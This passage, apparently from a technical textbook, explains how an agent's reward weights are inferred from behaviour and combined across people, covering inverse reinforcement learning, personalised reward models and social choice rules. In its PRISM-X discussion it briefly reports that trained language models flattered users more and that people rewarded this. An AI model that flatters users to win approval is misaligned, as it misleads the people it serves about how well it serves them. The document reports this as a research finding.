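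The designer has to estimate the demonstrator's totals from a limited number of trips. Abbeel and Ng showed that 2k·ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))² trips are enough for k factors, a discount factor γ, an allowed loss ε and an allowed failure probability δ. For three factors, 95% confidence and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total, that is about 2,900 trips. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the factors, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

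An agent that matches the totals also inherits the demonstrator's mistakes, because the bound limits how much better it can do than the demonstrator as well as how much worse. In another city, the demonstrator's old totals may be impossible to reach or needlessly low, so the agent needs the weights to choose well there.

### Choosing weights by probability

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave behaviour a probability instead of assuming that it was optimal. Write Φ(τ) for the factor totals of a single trajectory τ, such as one trip. The probability of a trajectory is then

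P(τ) = e^(w·Φ(τ)) / (the sum of e^(w·Φ) over all possible trajectories)

This is the logistic choice model with every trajectory as an option and β set to 1. The designer looks for the weights that make the observed trips most likely. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the fit, is

average totals observed − average totals expected under the current weights

If the demonstrator collects more of a factor than the model predicts, that factor's weight goes up. At the best fit the two amounts are equal, so this method also matches the demonstrator's totals. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match those totals, it picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond them.

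Suppose the owner makes ten trips and takes A seven times, C twice and B once. The average scores are 0.85 for speed, 0.34 for safety and 0.44 for quiet. With all weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so its average scores are 0.63, 0.57 and 0.57. The gradient is the difference, (0.22, −0.23, −0.13), so the first step raises the speed weight and lowers the other two.

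Even this doesn't always determine a single set of weights. Weights of (3.8, 0.9, 0) and (8.0, 4.3, 1.1) both predict 70% of trips on A, 20% on C and 10% on B. The difference between them, (4.2, 3.4, 1.1), adds the same 5.2 to every route's total, so the predicted choices don't change. Yet the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight is about 4.2 in the first set and 1.9 in the second. A fourth route with scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) would distinguish them. The owner would take it about as often as A under the first weights, and about 2.5 times as often as A under the second.

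A program can list every trajectory when there are three routes, but a robot arm has too many to list, so programs estimate the expected totals from a sample of trajectories.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability:

P(w given the behaviour) ∝ P(the behaviour given w) × P(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, how plausible the weights were before anyone watched the owner. In the example, the behaviour is equally likely under both weight vectors, so observing it doesn't change their relative plausibility. A prior that favours small weights will favour the first vector, and one that favours balanced weights will favour the second. The designer can at least see that the trips don't show which vector is right. In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, their methods performed much better than earlier heuristics.

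### Correcting a robot by hand

People who see a robot arm doing something wrong can simply push it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe how a robot can learn from the push. It bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the same direction and treats the result as the path the person wanted. Then it updates its weights:

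new w = w + α·(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

The number α sets the size of the step. The update is the maximum entropy gradient with the corrected path as the only demonstration and the planned path's totals in place of the expected totals. If a push raises the path's total for closeness to the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the weight of that factor goes up by 0.2. Since people find it easier to correct one thing at a time, Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the factor that the push changed most.

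The update goes wrong when the push is meant to correct for a factor missing from the robot's objective. Suppose the robot scores only its height above the table and the tilt of the cup it is carrying. The owner pushes the arm sideways because it is passing over a laptop, and the arm happens to drop slightly. The update changes the weights to favour a lower path, so next time the arm passes over the laptop again, a little closer to it.

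To detect this, the robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the factors it knows, and compares it with the actual push:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

A hard push that barely changes the height gives low confidence. If confidence is below a set threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new factor before it changes any weights.

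The person teaches the factor with *feature traces*. They move the arm from a place where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it no longer applies. Every earlier position should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 31 positions, the average length in the experiments, provides 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs. A second term in its training loss makes all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds the feature to its objective with a weight of zero and reprocesses the original push. The weight becomes negative because the push reduced the path's total for this feature.

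The researchers tested this on a seven-jointed arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. The robot already knew two features, the tilt of a coffee cup, which had a true weight of 0, and another with a true weight of 10. The missing feature also had a true weight of 10. The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations by maximum entropy. The robot that was taught the missing feature got closer to the true reward than the baseline at every amount of data, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, although a demonstration contained about twice as many positions as a trace.

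Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse. With ten traces per feature, the features they taught had far smaller errors than an untrained network and not significantly larger errors than features taught by an expert (p = 0.096). When only one feature was missing, rewards built on the novices' features still beat the baseline, which had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but there was no reliable advantage when novices had taught all the features. The researchers told the participants which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, so the study didn't test whether an ordinary user can notice a missing factor and then teach it.

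Later work has also learned factors separately from weights, but from other kinds of input. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu learn calibrated features from comparisons of two states instead of traces. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from a list of named values and learns both how to score each one and how an agent weighs them. It uses two simulations, a firefighting task and a choice of routes based on Shanghai's road network. In the firefighting task, learning to score the values was harder than learning the weights. On the road network, the values varied together, which made the weights harder to learn.

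### Mistakes that look like low weights

The robot's test can't distinguish a missing factor from a clumsy person, since either could explain a hard push that achieves little. All inference from behaviour has a version of this problem, because what people do depends both on their weights and on how well they act on them. If the owner keeps driving through a dangerous junction, they may care little about safety, not know about the danger, or be following a habit. A method that assumes perfect choices will record a low safety weight in each case.

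One response is to estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* puts a joint probability distribution over a person's preferences and policy, and reports estimating the preferences accurately even when the observed policy satisfied them poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models the mistakes in more detail, with language models as the demonstrators.

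Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games of one to five rounds. In each round, the model received 10 tokens of money and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that cost the model money but raised the two players' combined earnings, at least when both earned at the same rate. In the collective-risk game, both players might lose part of what they had kept if their contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number was the effort the model put into extracting from a shared stock that could collapse. The choices also changed an environmental score that never turned into money. The other player was a script whose rule the prompt disclosed, so the model didn't have to guess its partner's moves.

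The researchers described the model's preferences by

U = (θm·((1 − θa)·X + θa·Y) − θeq·|X − Y| + θenv·E) / 10

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the environmental score. The weight on money is θm, and θa is the share of that weight placed on the partner's earnings. The weight θeq is positive for an aversion to unequal earnings and negative for a preference for them, and θenv is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θm, θeq and θenv add up to 1. Five more parameters describe how the model's choices depart from maximising U.

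| Parameter | What it measures | Value for a perfect maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| β | How closely choices follow the calculated values | Very large |
| δ | How much later rounds count relative to the present one | 1 |
| ω | How often the model looks only one round ahead | 0 |
| b | Tendency to repeat the previous choice (negative for switching) | 0 |
| ε | How often the model picks at random | 0 |

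The probability of a choice is (1 − ε)·((1 − ω)·P_full + ω·P_one) + ε/11. P_full is the logistic choice probability for a player that considers all remaining rounds, and P_one is the logistic choice probability for a player that considers only the current round. Abels and colleagues estimated the weights and the five parameters together, so a low contribution could count partly as a lack of concern for the partner and partly as short-sightedness.

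The variety of games helps separate these explanations. A one-round game has no later rounds to plan for, so short-sightedness can't explain a low contribution. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harmed the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favoured opposite choices. For each game, the researchers ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once. The repetitions show how random a model's choices are.

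The models played the games both with no instructions about priorities and with 24 written personas, such as one that cared only about the environment. Without a persona, they were estimated to put almost no weight on their partner's earnings. The same models completed 15 choice tasks, most of them established measures of people's preferences. In those tasks, they split the weight on money about equally between themselves and a partner, and gave more weight to the environment. In the final round of the games, where planning and discounting play no part, the models still earned more for themselves than the tasks predicted, so short-sightedness can't fully explain the difference between the games and the tasks.

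With personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 with the intended weights in the three games. Finer differences were less reliable. Intended weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. The persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The 0.42 may not show weaker concern, because holding back in the common-pool game can both protect the stock and raise the player's own earnings, so it fits either motive.

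Abels and colleagues tested their model on scenarios they had left out of the fitting. Fitting the weights and the five behavioural parameters together predicted choices better than fitting only the behavioural parameters and keeping the weights at their intended values. Ordinary error therefore did not fully explain why the estimated weights differed from the instructions. Fitting both together also predicted choices better than fitting only the weights and assuming nearly perfect choices. When the researchers applied all the estimates from one game to another without refitting, the model usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a perfect maximiser with the intended weights.

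A model can predict behaviour well and still misjudge how much of it reflects weights and how much reflects mistakes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two together doesn't establish a unique division. Their priors also favour nearly perfect choices, so where the data fit both explanations, the estimates will lean towards unusual weights rather than mistakes. A designer who thinks mistakes are common could reasonably choose other priors and get different weights from the same games.

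### What would separate the two

Some explanations fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of it the designer sees. Only the product of β and w matters in the logistic model, so weights w with β = 1 give every choice the same probability as weights −w with β = −1. Behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish someone who values safety and usually chooses well by their own standards from someone who dislikes safety and usually chooses badly by theirs. Excluding the second person requires an assumption, and Abels and colleagues assume that β is never negative.

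If the designer assumes a particular form of error, more varied observations can resolve the remaining ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers demonstrators whose choices are random in the way the maximum entropy model describes. It characterises all the rewards that lead to a given policy in one environment, then shows that observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant.

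Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can help identify an agent's reward. Suppose the reward includes 4.5 for entering a certain street and −5 for leaving it one step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 discounts the later penalty to −4.5 on entry, so the two terms cancel and don't affect its route. A designer who watches only this agent can't tell whether its reward includes them. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is only −2.5 on entry, so the street becomes more attractive.

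Observing the owner in a new environment can also narrow down the weights. The owner's trips on routes A, B and C fitted a whole line of weight vectors. The fourth route would narrow these down to one if the owner used all four routes often enough to show how frequently they prefer each. The designer can look for such routes deliberately, as they would look for an informative question.

This works only if the owner's weights stay the same on the new routes and the designer has the right model of the owner's mistakes. An owner who wrongly believes that a dangerous type of junction is safe will make the same error in every city, and the estimated safety weight will be too low in all of them. The designer can test for this by showing the owner the accident records. If the owner still drives through the junctions, ignorance no longer explains the choice, but habit might. To test for habit, the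 designer can observe which route the owner chooses when roadworks close the usual one.

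## Weights that differ from person to person

So far the delivery agent has had one owner. Suppose it now works for a company whose staff disagree about how to weight speed, safety and quiet. Half use weights of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), half use (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and the designer gives the agent the average.

| Weights | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed group (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.710 | 0.430 | 0.680 | A |
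| Safety group (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.310 | 0.780 | 0.630 | B |
| Average (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | 0.510 | 0.605 | 0.655 | C |

Route C is everyone's second choice and a good compromise if all the staff have to share a route. Compared with their favourite routes, the speed group loses only 0.03 and the safety group loses 0.15. The safety group would lose 0.47 with route A, and the speed group would lose 0.28 with route B.

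If each delivery is for one person, C is a poor choice. The agent could take A for half the staff and B for the other half, which would raise the average total from 0.655 to 0.745. The compromise also depends on having a middle route. If roadworks close C, an agent using the average weights chooses B, and the speed group gets its last choice every time.

Pooling people's choices causes a similar problem. If half the staff always choose route A over route B and the other half always choose B over A, the pooled answers split evenly. A logistic model fitted to them will imply that the routes are equally good or that people answer at random, even though each person is consistent.

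### Shared features and personal weights

The main technical answer is to learn features that everyone shares and a short weight vector for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed this at Google DeepMind for language models. The reward that person h gives to a response y to a prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

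A neural network computes the features φ, which are the same for everyone, and w_h is the person's weight vector. The training data are ordinary comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the rater. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together, so nobody names the features or picks them in advance. For a new person, the designer freezes the features and fits only the weights to that person's comparisons. This is the same logistic regression as for a single owner, so it needs little data and computation.

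The paper also proves how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With m raters, n comparisons from each, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap for a given model is at most

(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(within/n + between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here "within" is how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, on average, and "between" is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Only the first is divided by n, so asking the same raters more questions can't remove the second. For example, with invented variances of 0.1 within and 0.02 between, a loss that runs from 0 to 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

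| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

If 100 raters have made 10,000 comparisons, collecting ten times as many from the same raters hardly helps, but spreading the original 10,000 over more raters helps a lot. The bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but a designer should probably collect more than one from each, since a single answer reveals very little about a rater's own weights. If everyone has the same preferences, personal weights only add complexity, and a model without them may need fewer examples.

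For their main experiments, Barreto and his co-authors invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. This gives 8,192 possible raters. They did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from about 61,000 training examples. They then tested it on 500 new raters. Given ten comparisons from each, a model with 32 features predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that features learned without distinguishing between raters lacked the information needed to personalise. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance.

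These raters' preferences were exact weighted sums, which favours a model built on weighted sums. In a more realistic test, the raters were eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on real people's judgments. The researchers held out one rater at a time and fitted its weights to 50 of its comparisons. Personal weights matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary data, where people agree more often.

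*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on real people. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated language model responses. The researchers used these ratings to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that represents each person by their own weights on a shared set of components, and another that learned from everyone's pooled ratings. Two years later, 530 of the raters came back and compared four versions without knowing which was which.

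| Version | Share of first responses preferred |
|---|---|
| Personal weights | 31.8% |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, people rated the personal version only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one, and did not rank it first significantly more often. Most of the gain therefore came from training on a varied group of people. Kirk and colleagues suggest the difference was small partly because people with different preferences also ask different questions, so a pooled model can partly adapt to the question. The personal weights may also have been imprecise, since each person supplied only a few conversations. Both trained versions flattered users more than the untrained ones did, and people rewarded this, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the model served them better.

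### Weights that people can read and edit

A person can't check a weight on a feature that has no name. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) proposed a way to name the features automatically. A language model looks at pairs of options, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth", and judges which of two options has more of each. A logistic model turns the judgments into scores. A regression then learns to predict these scores from an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the option's text.

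The program fits a person's weights on these dimensions to their choices. It also describes in words what it infers from each choice, for example that the person loves highly emotional films. In one version, the person keeps or deletes each statement. In the other, they can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages these answers into a stated weight vector, v, and looks for the weights w that minimise

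−ln(probability of the choices) + (λ/2)·‖w‖² + (μ/2)·‖w − v‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. A larger μ makes statements count for more relative to choices.

The researchers tested the method on 450 people who judged everyday moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting, in percentage points.

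| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or deleting statements, added to choices | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-step scale, added to choices | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, so the researchers also compared the named dimensions with the ten directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Naming the dimensions therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it let people edit their weights. Edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

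Participants also compared a summary of their preferences that used their edits with one that didn't. Every group preferred the edited summary, including the film group, where edits had not improved accuracy. People may like a summary because it repeats what they just said, so their approval is weak evidence that the weights are right. The method also has trouble with broader subjects. For responses from language models, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The researchers did not test the dimensions for language model responses on people.

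### Grouping people by their weights

A designer can also fit one weight vector to each group of similar people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people mostly agree on what each value means but differ in how much they care about it. Two employees might agree that route B is safer than route A but disagree about whether the extra safety is worth 14 minutes.

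Each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which one better respects each value and which one they prefer overall. The answers about single values train a common scoring, and the overall preferences determine the weights. The algorithm puts each person in the group whose weights best predict their preferences, then adjusts the weights and the scoring to fit the new groups, and repeats. It looks for a grouping that makes the following ratio small:

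(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

*Representativeness* is the share of a person's comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over people. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it discourages splitting people into near-identical groups. The agent keeps asking people about its current behaviour while it learns to act on each group's weights.

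The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism against "proximity", which meant saving lives no matter what, and 15 simulated people shared five weight vectors. In the other, a car balanced safety, comfort and reaching its destination, and 28 simulated people shared 14 weight vectors. The largest loss in the table is the most that any weighting loses when the groups' policies are used instead of the reference policies.

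| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: largest loss | Car: representativeness | Car: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from a fixed set of comparisons | 0.915 | 46.65 | 0.771 | 18.56 |
| Earlier method that keeps asking | 0.922 | 1.24 | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| New method | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.908 | 1.52 |

With a fixed set of comparisons, the learned objective predicted the firefighters' preferences almost as well as the earlier method did. But it led to useless policies, because the agent tried behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

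The new method found four or five groups of firefighters and four to six groups in the car task. The two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons and sometimes led to the same policy, so some of the groups may be unnecessary. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated all the people, whose preferences were again weighted sums. The method could also give misleading results if people disagree about what a value means. An employee who thinks quiet streets are dangerous at night might look like someone who cares little about safety.

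### How few answers are enough

Estimates of how many comparisons a new person must make range from none to about 50. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracies of 60% with one comparison, 65% with two, and 73% with either three or four, and concludes that three are enough. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 50 comparisons per new person in one of its tests. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses none. Its method uses the person's past writing to pick the draft closest to what they would have written, and does as well as the best method that fits personal weights to labelled comparisons.

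Methods that need few answers from each person rely on data from other people, or on other information about the person. If everyone answered the same three yes-or-no questions, the answers could sort them into at most eight groups. That may be enough to predict most of a typical person's choices, but someone with unusual priorities would get the weights of the people they most resemble.

Estimating a person's weights without this help takes more questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that estimating d weights to within an error of ε takes a number of comparisons at least proportional to d·log(1/ε). Their algorithm, which starts with every possible weight vector, needed about 40 questions per person. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation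 policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, because they think that choosing between two patients confuses the goal with the means of reaching it. Participants could also explain their answers in writing, but language models given these explanations predicted choices no better than the weighted sum did.

### Whether people's weights are stable

More answers from a person help only if their weights stay the same while they answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, changing it more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

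The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. With only 60 answers per model, the weights would vary somewhat even if the person's priorities stayed the same. But this variation shouldn't grow with time, and agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the change in priorities is therefore probably real. People with unstable answers and unstable models were also harder to predict. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for people who were stable on both.

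Some participants relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier weights better, or still making up their minds, which would make the later weights better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these cases from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which a person scored identical content differently. It attributed 57% of them to people having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot, and found only one real change of preference. People's general descriptions of what they want seem more stable. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, 92% agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit it. A person can truthfully say for years that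 they care about safety while the rate at which they trade it for speed changes from week to week.

### One policy for everyone

When one decision affects everybody, as with a national policy for allocating hearts, somebody has to choose a rule for combining people's individual weights. The simplest rule is to average them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed this for the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars.

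If each person scores options with a weighted sum, an agent that uses the average of their weights will choose the option with the highest average score. An argument for this approach goes back to a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, described in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026). If individuals and a social planner all follow expected utility theory, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count.

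When weights are averaged, people can gain by exaggerating. If the speed group reports (1, 0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the average becomes (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and the agent takes route A. If the safety group responds by reporting (0, 1, 0), the average becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the agent takes route B and ranks the compromise route last. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that when two groups of unequal size report strategically, the larger group wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome in which neither group randomises its report.

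Even honest averaging gives minorities less than their share. If the options vary equally in all directions, we can calculate how often a 30% minority wins a dispute from the angle between the two groups' weight vectors. The minority wins 28% of disputes when the angle is 63°, as it is between the speed and safety groups, but only 13% when it is 150° and the groups want nearly opposite things.

Other rules protect the minority to different degrees. The table shows how large the speed group must be for the agent to take the group's favourite route when everyone is honest.

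| Rule | Speed group needed for route A |
|---|---|
| Median of each weight | More than 50% |
| Average of the weights | More than 91.4% |
| Product of people's totals (Nash) | More than 94.3% |
| Total of the worst-off person | 100% |
| Weights of a randomly chosen person | A's chance equals the group's share |

Taking the median of each weight makes exaggeration less useful, because moving an extreme report further out doesn't change the median. But if a majority agrees on the weights, the medians equal those weights and the minority has no influence.

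*Random dictatorship* uses the weights of one person picked at random. Nobody gains by lying about their weights, and a group's chance of having its weights used is proportional to its size. But the rule can miss compromises that would serve every group better. With two groups of equal size, it gives the speed group an average total of 0.57 and the safety group 0.545, whereas route C would give them 0.68 and 0.63.

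Averaging ignores how totals are distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a sum treats a population where half have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 the same as one where everybody has 0.5. The *Nash* rule instead multiplies people's totals together, which gives more weight to gains for people who have little. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that this rule makes sense only when all the totals are positive. Changing what counts as zero can also change the choice. The *maximin* rule, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed, maximises the total of the worst-off person, so one member of the safety group could keep a thousand colleagues on route C.

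Another option is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of people's totals from their average. This score can fall even when one person gains and nobody loses. Suppose two people each have a total of 0.5 and one of them rises to 0.9. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.2, so with a multiplier of 2 the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

All the rules that add or compare people's totals need a common scale. In the example, everyone's weights add up to 1. If the designer instead gave each person's best route a 1 and their worst a 0, the speed group would need 86.4% instead of 91.4% under the average rule. Using only rankings avoids the need for a common scale. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter that ranks 100 possible policies using its own 24 weights. But as *Welfarist Control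 Design* (2026) explains, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one person all the power.

None of these rules is neutral, so the choice between them needs its own justification. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in high-stakes settings that justification may have to come from institutions or from the people affected, and that researchers should report who sets any limits on acceptable preferences. The choice of whose feedback to collect also matters, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare rules to it. The company in the example has asked only its staff, although the pedestrians along route A bear some of the danger.

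Disagreement about weights sometimes matters less when a better policy is available. Zilberstein and colleagues combined their participants' weights to maximise total welfare, then optimised a heart allocation policy for the combined weights. Measured by those weights, current US policy achieved 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. The new policy was also better on nearly every objective, so most other ways of combining the weights would probably favour it too.

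## How weights select an agent's policy

The expected totals of a policy π, one for each factor, are the coordinates of a point μ(π). The weight vector w is an arrow from the origin in the same space. The weighted total w·μ(π) is the arrow's length multiplied by how far the point lies in the arrow's direction, so the best policy for those weights is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction.

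*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) uses a guinea pig in a maze to illustrate how weights select a policy. The guinea pig can eat at one of four locations, which hold different amounts of hay and carrot. Its weights on the two foods add up to 1.

| Location | Hay | Carrot | Best when the hay weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | above 0.6 |
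| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | never |

Location 4 is Pareto-optimal, since it has more hay than location 3 and more carrot than location 1, but no weights make it the best choice. It comes closest at a hay weight of 0.6, where it is worth 0.58 and locations 1 and 3 are both worth 0.60.

### Regions of weight space

The guinea pig's choice stays the same over a whole range of weights and then changes abruptly. The delivery agent behaves in the same way. Suppose its quiet weight is 0.1, its speed weight is a, and its safety weight is the remaining 0.9 − a. The three routes then total:

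- A: 0.21 + 0.8a
- B: 0.95 − 0.7a
- C: 0.54 + 0.1a

The agent takes B when a is small and switches to A when a passes 0.74/1.5, or about 0.493. At that point A and B both total 0.605 and C totals 0.589, so the agent never takes C. Raising the speed weight from 0.10 to 0.49 would not change the agent's choice, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.50 would shorten the trip by 14 minutes and cut its safety score from 1.0 to 0.2.

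The agent takes route C only if the quiet weight is at least 0.126. If the quiet weight is 0.3, for example, the agent takes B for speed weights below 0.29, C between 0.29 and 0.56, and A above that. Over the triangle of possible weights, A is best in 21.5% of the area, B in 33.6% and C in 44.9%.

Each of these regions is convex, meaning that if a policy is best under two weight vectors, it is also best under every vector on the line between them. This is because averaging the inequalities that hold at the two ends gives the inequality in between. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé use this property to map the regions in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. With two factors, their program finds the best policy at each end of the range of weights. If the two policies differ, it tries the midpoint, and it keeps splitting any interval whose ends have different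 best policies.

In one test problem, a submarine searches for treasure, and ten Pareto-optimal policies trade time against value. One policy was best over a large part of the range of weights, and the others shared the rest. A designer who tried evenly spaced weights would therefore keep finding the same policy.

A designer can sometimes search faster by going straight to the weights at which two known policies tie. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that does this. Suppose the designer knows that route B is best at a speed weight of 0 and route A is best at 0.9. The two tie at a weight of 0.493, each with a total of 0.605. If no other route has a higher total at that weight, then either A or B is best at every weight from 0 to 0.9, and the designer can stop searching.

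The number of regions can be small even when an agent has many possible policies. In another of Barrett and Narayanan's examples, an agent leaves its base to collect two resources. Two squares hold enemies, and each time the agent steps on one, it has a 10% chance of losing everything it carries and starting again from the base. The three factors are attacks and the two resources. Across all non-negative weights, only six policies are ever best. They differ in which resources the agent fetches and which enemy squares it avoids, so a small change in weights can replace one complete plan with another.

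### Raising one weight

Suppose the designer raises the weight of factor i by d and leaves the other weights alone. Let π be a best policy before the change and π′ a best policy after it. Then

w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′)

w·μ(π′) + d·μᵢ(π′) ≥ w·μ(π) + d·μᵢ(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives μᵢ(π′) ≥ μᵢ(π). Raising a factor's weight therefore never lowers an optimal agent's total on that factor, though it may leave the total unchanged.

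Raising the weight on one factor can raise or lower the agent's totals on the others. An agent whose owner sets the weights to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) takes route A, while one whose owner sets them to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) takes route B. If both owners keep raising the weight on quiet, both agents end up on route C. The first agent switches when the quiet weight passes 0.19, and its safety score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The second switches at 0.325, and its safety score falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

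The proof also works if the designer rescales the weights afterwards to add to 1, since rescaling doesn't affect the choice. The proof fails if the extra weight comes from only one of the other factors. Suppose one route scores (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) on speed, safety and quiet, and another scores (0.4, 0.1, 1.0). With weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the first wins by 0.58 to 0.43. If the designer moves 0.3 from safety to speed, the second wins by 0.52 to 0.46, although it is slower. Safety's loss of weight relative to quiet matters more here than speed's gain. This reversal can't happen with only two factors.

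The guarantee covers only agents that find an optimal policy, which real training often fails to do. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), putting more weight on one aspect of quality did not improve that aspect in a small language model.

### Which policies weights can reach

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For points drawn on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A weighted sum can single out only the corners of this shape, and location 4 in the maze lies inside it.

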